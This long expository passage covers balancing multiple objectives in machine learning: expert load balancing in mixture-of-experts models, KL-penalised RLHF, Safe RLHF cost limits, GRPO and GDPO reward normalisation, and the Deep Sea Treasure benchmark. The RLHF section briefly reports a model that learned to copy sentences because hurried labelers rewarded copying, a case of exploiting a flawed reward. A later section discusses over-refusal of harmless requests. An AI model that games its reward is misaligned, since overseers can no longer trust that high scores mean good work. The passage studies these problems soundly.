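Wang and colleagues compared the bias rule with a penalty at α = 0.001. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain the predictions are, so lower is better. A perplexity of 9.5 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 9.5 equally likely tokens. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeded an even share, averaged over the layers.

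| Parameters | Method | Perplexity | Excess load on busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Penalty | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Penalty | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The bias rule made the loads far more even but improved perplexity by only about 0.6%. The improvement nearly disappeared when the router used softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1, instead of scoring each expert separately. Perplexity was then 9.599 with the bias rule and 9.604 with the penalty, although the busiest expert's excess load was 3% with the rule and 94% with the penalty. For that test, Wang and colleagues used the α that gave the lowest perplexity, so the model trained with a well-tuned penalty predicted almost as well, but its load was very uneven.

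The bias rule has its own setting, the update rate u. At u = 0.0001 the biases adapted too slowly early in training, and at 0.01 they fluctuated too much later. Wang and colleagues tuned u only on the smaller model, and the value they chose also worked on the larger one.

Han and Zhong's results partly differ from these. They trained 216 models with 1 billion parameters each to find good settings for four balancing methods. The penalty gave the most even loads, with an average imbalance of 0.074 compared with 0.089 for the original bias rule, but the worst predictions, with a loss of 3.690 compared with 3.654. One possible reason is that they selected a much larger α of 1. They also trained on WikiText-103, which has only about 100 million words, and the models went through it more than 200 times. The results may therefore not carry over to ordinary language-model training.

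The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains some evidence from larger models. DeepSeek trained a model with 229 billion parameters once with balancing penalties and once with biases. With biases, the model's score rose from 70.7 to 74.5 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but fell from 68.3 to 67.2 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Its scores on most of the other benchmarks improved.

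### Balancing each text or the whole batch

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the penalty formula measures balance within one sequence (a single stretch of text), while the bias rule counts tokens across a whole batch of sequences. The bias rule's better predictions could therefore have come from the wider count rather than from removing the penalty's gradient.

Whether the penalty applies to each sequence or to the whole batch matters when experts specialize. Suppose a batch has one sequence of code and one of poetry, equally long. Experts 1 and 2 split the code equally, experts 3 and 4 split the poetry equally, and the router gives each token's chosen expert a probability of 1. Each expert gets a quarter of the batch's tokens, so N × Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1 for the batch. Within the code sequence, the fractions are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the value is 2. A penalty on each sequence would push code toward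 the poetry experts even though the load across the batch is already even.

DeepSeek tested this by adding a third version, a penalty on the balance of the whole batch. The table gives the loss on held-out text:

| Parameters | Penalty per sequence | Penalty per batch | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
| 3 billion | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

Once the penalty covered the whole batch, models trained with the bias rule predicted no better than those trained with the penalty. At least in these small models, the balancing gradient did no measurable harm by itself.

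Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, reached a similar conclusion in work led by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. They point out that most open-source training software computes the penalty separately on each group of chips, and each group sees only a few sequences at a time. These sequences often come from the same field, such as law or programming. Qiu and colleagues had the groups share their token counts before computing the penalty. They tested this on a model with 3.4 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens:

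| Method | Sequences counted together | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 4 | 8.167 |
| Penalty | 32 | 8.062 |
| Penalty | 512 | 8.038 |
| Bias | 4 | 8.521 |
| Bias | 512 | 8.080 |

Both methods did much better when load was measured over 512 sequences instead of 4. The bias rule did worse than the penalty in both cases, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the two versions used different scoring functions. Measuring load over more sequences also helped larger models, lowering perplexity from 5.778 to 5.603 in one with 15 billion parameters.

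Changing α could not achieve the same gain. While counting four sequences together, Qiu and colleagues lowered α from 0.008 to 0.004 and then to 0.001, but perplexity never fell below 8.154. As with the pollution penalty that ignored the reserve generator, the main problem was the quantity in the penalty rather than its weight.

A wider count could also help simply because it includes more tokens, which makes the estimate less noisy. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty on a random sample from the whole batch, using only as many tokens as four sequences contain. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with all 512 sequences, so the benefit came from the variety of the text. Under the wider count, experts began to specialize in fields such as mathematics, which hardly happened when each small group had to be balanced.

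The wider count slows training, because the load on one set of chips can be uneven at a given moment even if the overall load is even. In a model with 43 billion parameters, each training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Adding back a local penalty at 1% of the main penalty's weight cut this to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795.

### Balancing in recent open models

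DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, mainly uses the bias rule. DeepSeek set u to 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and to zero for the last 500 billion, which fixed the biases. It also kept a penalty on each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance within it, with α = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in *Switch Transformers*. The model therefore still uses an auxiliary loss, although DeepSeek calls the bias method "auxiliary-loss-free".

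DeepSeek-V4, from 2026, keeps both the biases and the small penalty on each sequence. In its first several mixture-of-experts layers, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts by its identity, so those layers have no learned routing to balance. Other developers still rely mainly on the penalty. Qiu and colleagues report that the developers of MiniMax-01, a 2025 model with 456 billion parameters, share token counts within groups of chips, mainly so that fewer tokens exceed an expert's capacity and go unprocessed.

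Researchers are still refining the feedback rule. *ID Balancing* (2026) applies PID control to models in which each token uses an extremely small share of the experts. PID control extends the PI control that engineers use to steady a Lagrange multiplier.

It is also questionable whether training should aim for equal loads at all. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may need its experts to specialize unevenly, while the hardware runs best under an even load. Engineers can deal with part of the hardware problem outside the loss. For example, a run of requests about one subject can overload DeepSeek-V3's experts for that subject, so DeepSeek deploys extra copies of experts to spread the work.

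## Language models trained to be helpful, harmless and concise

Software can count how many tokens an expert receives, but whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless is a matter of human judgment. Developers therefore train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in three steps:

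1. The language model writes four answers to each prompt, and a person picks the best.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people pick.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need the gradient of the score, so the score can come from a person, a neural network or a simple format check.

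### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The reward model has seen only a limited set of judgments, so its scores are unreliable for text unlike the text people judged. A language model that pursues the score alone can end up writing incoherent text that scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore train on

reward − β × log(π/ρ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, ρ is the probability that the starting model gives to the same answer, and β is the penalty weight. Suppose the starting model would write a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the trained model writes it once in 10. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46.

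The log ratio, averaged over the trained model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats. It is zero when the trained and starting models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favors answers that the starting model rarely gave.

Ziegler and colleagues also give the best possible policy under this reward. The policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In a constructed example, the starting model gives a curt answer with probability 0.9 and a polite one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively.

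| β | Probability of the polite answer | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| No penalty | 100% | 2.30 |

The average reward is a linear function of the probabilities and the divergence is convex, so a weighted sum of the two can reach every compromise on their trade-off curve by varying β. This holds exactly only if training can set every probability freely, which a real network's parameters don't allow.

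### Adjusting β toward a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences because of random differences between runs. This made the models hard to compare, so in some experiments they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

e = (divergence − target)/target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller caps it at 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the divergence is 5.4 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Even at the maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double, so one noisy measurement can't change it much. Under this controller, β acts much like a Lagrange multiplier, except that it changes by percentages and so never reaches zero.

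The target was 10 nats for cheerful continuations of a story and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones. Each continuation had 24 tokens, so at 10 nats the trained model typically gave each token about 1.5 times its original probability. A target makes runs comparable, but people are no more likely to have a preference between 6 and 7 nats than between two values of β. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

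People preferred the trained model's continuations to the starting model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. But a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point doesn't help when the reward itself favors the wrong thing, as happened with summaries. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers in a hurry checked for copying as a sign of accuracy.

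A later paper, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), sets a separate β for each pair of answers in the training data and carries the average over to the next training step.

### Separate scores for help and harm

A chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless. If labelers give only one overall ranking, each must decide how much harm a helpful answer may do. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked labelers to rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Labelers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% for a single overall ranking.

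The helpfulness rankings are used to train a reward model, and the safety data to train a cost model. The cost is positive for answers the model classifies as harmful and negative for those it classifies as safe. It is roughly the log-odds that an answer is harmful, so a cost of 0 means an even chance and a cost of −3 means a chance of about 5%.

Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first of three rounds and at −3 in the other two, and enforced it with a Lagrange multiplier.

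Researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts, according to human labelers. After three rounds of training, the share fell to 2.45%, and people also rated the new model's answers as more helpful. The limit on harmfulness doesn't account for all of the improvement, because each round also added new human judgments, and from the second round the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

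A comparison with fixed weights is more informative about the limit itself. Dai and colleagues trained models on reward − ν × cost for seven values of ν:

| Fixed weight ν | Result, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Too much emphasis on helpfulness |
| 1 and 2 | Both goals improved, but less than with Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 and 100 | Too much emphasis on harmlessness |

These results weakly support an adaptive weight. Dai and colleagues present the win rates only as a graph, and they tried no fixed weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match any limit on average cost, since average reward and average cost are both linear in the answer probabilities and the divergence penalty makes the objective strictly concave. The multiplier's advantage may therefore be that it finds a good weight in one run and adjusts it as the model improves.

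The method needs a lot of computing power. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that it requires training three models, which takes much more memory. But using a fixed ν requires the same three models, so most of the extra computation and memory comes from scoring help and harm separately.

### What a limit on the average allows

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. They limited the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. A language model that samples its answers gives almost any string of tokens some small probability.

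The two requirements can lead to very different models. Suppose a model gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6. The average is −3, so the model meets the limit from the later rounds, although one answer in ten is clearly harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe answers offset harmful ones. The paper's remedy is to count every negative cost as zero. The average in the example then becomes 0.6, and it can reach zero only if no answer is harmful. In the paper's experiments, this made models safer than Safe RLHF did.

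Developers can also limit the share of harmful answers. In the example, one answer in ten is harmful, so the share is 10%, which exceeds a limit of 5% no matter how safe the other nine are. This measure is easy to understand, but a mildly harmful answer counts as much as a disastrous one.

Successors to Safe RLHF have changed its limit on average cost in other ways. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit with a high-confidence guarantee of safety, which addresses the risk that a model meets its limit only by chance on the available data. Neither change corrects errors in the cost model, whose safe-or-unsafe classifications matched human labels only about 85% of the time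 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed weight but applies the penalty only when the average cost of a batch of answers exceeds the limit. The one-parameter example from the start shows why this is better than an ordinary fixed penalty. The error there is ½(θ − 4)², and ½θ² may be at most 2. If the penalty is λ times the amount by which ½θ² exceeds 2, the total loss is lowest at θ = 2 for every λ above 1, so the designer only has to choose a large enough λ. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism of fixed weights. But the limit still applies to an average, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

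### Several rewards in one score

Developers often want a model to get the answer right, follow a format and keep it short, and they give a separate reward for each. Many of them train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids that by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing them:

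advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before calculating the advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows that this can hide information about the individual rewards.

Suppose the model writes two answers to each question and gets 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the right format. On one question, the first answer gets 0 points and the second gets 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. On another question, the first answer gets 0 points and the second gets 2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages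 are again −0.71 and 0.71. Training therefore reinforces an answer that meets both goals no more than one that meets a single goal.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

| Total rewards | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. This keeps the ratio between 0.71 and 1.41.

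GRPO still favors the better answer in both cases, but it loses information about how strongly one question should count compared with another. Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO helps when all the totals are equal, for example when three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 points for one goal and 0, 0 and 1 for the other. But if the two goals have equal weights, their normalized scores cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from that group under either method.

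They tested both methods on teaching a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Leaving out the division also gives a larger advantage to the answer that meets both goals, but the model never learned the format in this test. A model with 3 billion parameters gained less from GDPO, with accuracy rising from 39.20% to 40.87%.

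Other researchers have since adopted GDPO, for example to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators in *APE* (2026).

### When one goal is easier

Liu and colleagues also trained three models to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within that length. The hardest test was AIME, an American high-school competition:

| Model | Training | Correct | Too long |
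|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but every trained model solved fewer AIME problems than it had before training. Across three models and five math tests, GDPO led to fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It led to higher accuracy in 10, lower accuracy in 4 and a tie in 1.

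Models learn to keep answers short much more easily than they learn to answer correctly. The smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy dropped. One response is to lower the weight on length, which Liu and colleagues tried with the 7B model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 points at length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and rose clearly only at 0.25.

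Suppose a language model solves a hard problem 5% of the time with a short answer and 25% of the time with a long one. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a short answer earns a bonus of w, the expected reward is 0.05 + w for a short answer and 0.25 for a long one. The short answer has the higher expected reward whenever w is above 0.2, so lowering w from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change which answer the training favors.

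Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward so that a short answer earned the length point only if it was correct. In the example, a short answer then earns an average reward of 0.05 × (1 + w), and the long answer earns more for any w below 4. On an easy problem that the model solves 90% of the time with a short answer and 92% with a long one, the short answer earns more unless w is below about 0.02. The reward therefore favors a long answer only when the extra length raises accuracy enough to make up for the lost length point.

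The results fit this explanation. With GDPO and the new reward, the 7B model solved 57.7% of AIME problems, more than before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. On MATH, an easier test, only 1.4% were too long. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the weight could be used to control length. With GRPO and the new reward, the model solved 53.3% of AIME problems, and 29.2% of its answers were too long.

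The same approach worked with three rewards. When Liu and colleagues used GDPO to train the 7B model to write programs, adding a reward for code that runs without errors cut the share of faulty programs on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%. The share of tests passed hardly changed, from 65.8% to 65.6%.

### Limits under group normalization

Normalization can also cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose a scorer estimates that two answers to a harmful request have a 0.2 and a 0.6 chance of being harmful. Each answer's basic reward is 1 minus its chance of being harmful, and a multiplier λ subtracts a penalty of λ times that chance. With λ = 0 the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and with λ = 3 they are 0.2 and −1.4. After normalization, both pairs become 0.71 and −0.71, so raising λ has no effect.

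Han (2026) observed this in *Safety as a Budget* when training a small model to answer questions about images. The multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% without any limit. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyze the more general case of a reward with several limits. Since all the terms share one standard deviation, changing one multiplier also changes how strongly the other terms affect training. Like GDPO, their method normalizes each term before multiplying it by its weight. In the example above, the advantages at λ = 3 are then 2.83 and −2.83. In tests on a grid game, a driving benchmark and math problems, models trained this way kept to their limits better without doing worse at the task.

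Han also found a second problem, which was that the scorer overestimated how often the model refused harmless requests. Training used separate 10% limits for harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. On harmless requests, the scorer reported an average refusal probability of 18% when the true rate was 2%. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising, and the resulting pressure to answer worked against the limit on harm. Such a scorer can still rank answers well, which is enough for ordinary training, but enforcing a limit also requires an accurate average.

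Han corrected the averages with a few hundred labeled answers and compared the results over three runs, using separate normalization for both versions with limits:

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The limits applied to training prompts, which Han had chosen to be difficult, so the test results may differ from them. In another set of runs with corrected scores, models trained with harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harmful answers to 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% of test prompts, respectively. Stricter limits reduced harmful answers, but the model with the 5% limit still exceeded it.

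Han also tried fixing the weight λ at 2. In one run, 9.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.1% in one run with an adaptive λ that ended at 2.09. The difference could be due to chance, or adjusting λ during training could work better than fixing it near its final value from the start.

### One score for many tokens

Writing an answer fits the definition of a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

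An answer usually gets one score as a whole. In Safe RLHF, the reward model and the cost model give 0 at every token except the last. GRPO and GDPO give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it. Only the divergence penalty applies token by token. If the trained model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the starting model did, the log ratios add up to 9.5, and with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the penalty for the answer is 0.95.

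A language model receives no outside input while it writes an answer, so one could equally treat the whole answer as a single action. RLHF is therefore a weak test of the view that several goals should be handled as a sequential decision problem. Developers still have to choose β (the weight on the KL penalty), a limit on harm and a weight on length.

Longer interactions are more sequential. Dai and colleagues trained only on single questions and answers and left conversations for later work. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that queries a search engine while working on a question, so a badly chosen query affects the information the model has for its next decision.

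## Deep Sea Treasure: several goals in a sequential decision problem

Deep Sea Treasure is a sequential decision problem small enough to solve exactly. A language model that queries a search engine also makes many decisions in a row, but nobody can calculate the best possible policy for it. Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed Deep Sea Treasure in 2011 to test reinforcement learning with several goals, and *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) still describes it as a standard benchmark.

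A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid with 10 columns and 11 rows, and moves up, down, left or right at each step. Ten treasures lie on a sea floor that slopes down to the right, and the dive ends when the submarine reaches one of them. The agent receives two separate rewards at each step: −1 for time, and the value of the treasure if it has reached one. Deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach.

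Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, consider the benchmark too simple to represent practical tasks, since it has only about 60 positions and four moves. Because it is so small, researchers know its trade-off curve exactly. As *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the curve consists of the shortest route to each treasure. The submarine can't move diagonally, so it takes one step for each column it crosses and each row it descends. The most valuable treasure is 9 columns across and 10 rows down, which takes 19 steps.

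We can combine the two goals into one number by subtracting c units of treasure for each step, which gives the weighted sum treasure − c × steps. The table shows the original treasure values and the weighted sums for two choices of c. The last column shows the average treasure a random policy can collect in the same average number of steps.

| Treasure | Steps | Sum at c = 5 | Sum at c = 8 | Average treasure with a random policy |
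|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | −13 | −22 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | −22 | −37 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | −30 | −51 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | −32 | −56 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | −29 | −56 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | −41 | −80 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | −20 | −62 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | −11 | −62 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 29 | −28 | 124.0 |

The farthest treasure has a higher sum than the nearest when 124 − 19c is greater than 1 − c, that is, when c is below 123/18, or about 6.8. At that value of c, both have a sum of −5.8, and the highest sum among the other eight is −18.5. So a weighted sum always picks either the nearest or the farthest treasure, and none of the others is a supported point.

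*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) confirms that two policies cover every choice of weights on the original map. It redesigns the map so that each of the ten treasures is best for about a tenth of the possible weights. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), the new method found all ten points on the original curve, while an older method, RA, found only the two extremes.

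Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the treasures. In a common version, the treasures are worth between 0.7 and 23.7, and each one gives the highest sum for some penalty per step. With a penalty of 1.05 per step, for instance, the best choice is a treasure worth 15.1 that takes 8 steps to reach. A method that does well on this version may therefore still fail on the original.

### Random policies and average returns

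In the starting cell, moving down reaches the nearest treasure in one step, while moving right still allows the agent to reach the farthest one. An agent that moves down with probability ½ and otherwise goes for the farthest treasure collects on average (1 + 124)/2 = 62.5 units of treasure in (1 + 19)/2 = 10 steps. Going for the treasure worth 50 yields less and takes 14 steps. The last column of the table shows that, for each of the eight treasures in between, a random policy of this kind is better than going straight for that treasure.

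The same holds for any two policies. If an agent follows policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise, each of its average returns is p times the average for A plus (1 − p) times the average for B. Every point on the straight line between two achievable averages is therefore also achievable, which makes the set of average returns convex. A convex set has no dents, so every Pareto-optimal average is a supported point.

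Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) show in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that no random policy, however complicated, can lie beyond the edge formed by mixing non-random ones. If one did, it would have a higher weighted sum than any such mixture for some choice of weights. But once the weights are fixed, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a non-random optimal policy. That policy would also lie beyond the edge, which is a contradiction.

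Random choice also takes less storage here than it did for the networks with conflicting losses, because the designer can store a single policy that mixes two plans instead of several networks.

The weight still doesn't determine the mixture. At c = 123/18 (about 6.8), going near, going far and every random mixture of the two have the same weighted sum, so maximizing the sum doesn't favor the mixture that averages 62.5 units in 10 steps over any other.

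An agent that makes many decisions can also reach such averages without randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from D. J. White with three actions, whose rewards toward two goals are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. Alternating between the first two actions averages 1.5 toward each goal, compared with 1 for always taking the third. If later rewards count for less, alternating is still better for both goals as long as each step counts for more than half as much as the one before. A submarine that makes many dives could likewise alternate between the nearest and the farthest treasure.

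### Average results and single runs

Suppose a submarine's battery lasts 15 steps, and its owner needs at least 40 units of treasure to cover the cost of the dive. Only the treasure worth 50 meets both conditions. The random policy averages 62.5 units in 10 steps, but every dive fails because the submarine either brings back only 1 unit or its battery runs out before step 19.

To describe the difference, let u be a utility function, which turns the returns on all goals into one number that measures how satisfied the user is. Here u is 1 if the treasure is at least 40 and the steps are at most 15, and 0 otherwise. There are two ways to score a policy:

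- scalarized expected return (SER): u(average returns);
- expected scalarized return (ESR): average of u(returns).

The random policy scores 1 by the first criterion and 0 by the second, while going for the treasure worth 50 scores 1 by both. The two criteria always agree when u is a weighted sum, so an engineer who adds up weighted rewards never has to choose between them.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a daily commute. An employee with flexible hours can make up for late arrivals with early ones, so their average arrival time matters. Someone who pays a fine for each late arrival needs a policy that works every day. Similarly, a patient who will undergo a treatment only once needs it to work that time. Hayes and colleagues add that a patient would probably object to a random choice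 of medicine, and that no dam operator should follow a policy with some chance of flooding a town by emptying the reservoir.

Convex averages therefore don't help a user who cares about each run. That user may want one of the eight treasures that no weighted sum selects, and may also need a more complicated policy. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. This works because total reward is a sum, but when u is nonlinear, the utility of that total generally can't be split into the same two parts.

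In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a user cares only about the smaller of two total rewards. The agent reaches a state where one action gives rewards of (4, 4) and the other gives (0, 5). If it has received (3, 3) so far, the first action is better, because it leads to (7, 7) instead of (3, 8). If it has received (5, 0), the second is better, because it leads to (5, 5) instead of (9, 4). The right action depends on past rewards. Adding the totals so far to the state solves this, but can greatly increase the number of states.

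### Keeping the rewards separate

Deep Sea Treasure has a vector reward, with one entry for time and one for treasure. A designer could add the two entries before training, but Roijers and colleagues identify three situations that justify keeping them separate.

Sometimes the weights are unknown during training. For example, a transport company might have to buy pollution credits whose price changes daily. If planning the whole transport network takes longer than a day, the company can compute in advance a set of plans that contains the best one for any price, then pick from the set each morning.

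In other cases, people can't state the weights at all. A council may be unable to say how many minutes of travel time a beautiful view is worth, but still able to choose between three actual railway plans. Roijers and colleagues note that decision analysts usually present the alternatives before asking for preferences, because hypothetical trade-offs are harder to judge.

The last situation is the one in the battery example, where the user knows exactly what they want but it isn't a weighted sum.

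Hayes and colleagues add that preferences can change. A new government may value military equipment differently from the last, and an agent trained on one fixed sum would then need retraining. People may also discover a missing goal only after seeing the results. If a traffic policy reduces pollution across a city but leaves it high around a school, planners can split pollution into two goals, one for the city and one for sensitive places.

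Hayes and colleagues also criticize the usual way of choosing a reward, in which an engineer adjusts numbers until the behavior looks acceptable. Their example is a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. Researchers first trained it on a single reward, with acceptable results. In a later study, researchers tried several utility functions and found better controllers. Separate rewards can also help explain a decision. If a robot breaks a vase, it is more useful to learn that swerving around it would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 percentage points than that swerving would have lowered the total score by 3.451.

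These are good reasons to delay choosing weights, but someone still has to choose among the policies. The number of policies to prepare depends on the user. In Deep Sea Treasure, two are enough for anyone who cares about average returns and accepts a random choice between them, but covering every user who cares about the result of a single dive takes all ten. In larger problems, the full trade-off curve may contain too many policies to compute.

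### A pollution cap over two days

A constrained Markov decision process is useful when the acceptable level of one goal is known. The agent maximizes its expected return, or minimizes its expected cost, while keeping the expected totals of other quantities within stated limits.

Suppose the operator of the coal and gas plants must supply 1,000 MWh on each of two days. As before, coal costs $30 and emits 1 tonne per MWh, and gas emits 0.4 tonnes. Gas costs $40 per MWh on the first day and $60 on the second.

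| Plan | Cost | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Coal on both days | $60,000 | 2,000 t |
| Gas on day 1, coal on day 2 | $70,000 | 1,400 t |
| Half coal, half gas on both days | $80,000 | 1,400 t |
| Gas on day 1, one-third gas on day 2 | $80,000 | 1,200 t |
| Gas on both days | $100,000 | 800 t |

If the law limits emissions to 700 tonnes on each day, the operator has to burn half coal and half gas on both days, which costs $80,000. A single cap of 1,400 tonnes, counted over the two days together, allows the same total pollution but costs only $70,000, because the operator can burn gas while it is cheap.

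A carbon price also leads to the cheaper plan. Gas becomes the better choice above $16.7 a tonne on the first day and above $50 on the second, so at any price in between, the operator burns gas and then coal. If someone has set the price within this fairly wide range, the operator needs no explicit cap and can decide each day separately, because the price already accounts for the value of saving a tonne for later.

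With a cap of 1,200 tonnes, no price selects the required mix, as in the one-day example. The cheapest plan now includes 333 MWh of gas on the second day, but a price below $50 a tonne leads to all coal that day, and one above $50 to all gas.

Planning ahead matters more when tomorrow's gas price is uncertain. Suppose it will be either $32 or $60, and the operator must stay under 1,400 tonnes at either price. If the two prices are equally likely, burning gas tomorrow costs an average of $16 per MWh more than burning coal. Burning gas today costs only $10 more, so the operator shouldn't wait. If the $32 price has a probability of 80%, the average extra cost of waiting falls to $7.60, and the operator should burn coal today and gas tomorrow. To follow such a policy, the operator has to track how much of the cap is left, so that amount becomes part of the state.

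### The right cost without the right policy

The 1,200-tonne cap illustrates a theorem that Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Written for costs, and with one limit, the theorem is

lowest cost within the limit = max over λ ≥ 0 of min over policies of [cost + λ(emissions − limit)].

The right side is the best value obtainable with a Lagrange multiplier. In many problems it is lower than the left side, and the difference is the duality gap. The theorem guarantees a gap of zero if all rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit.

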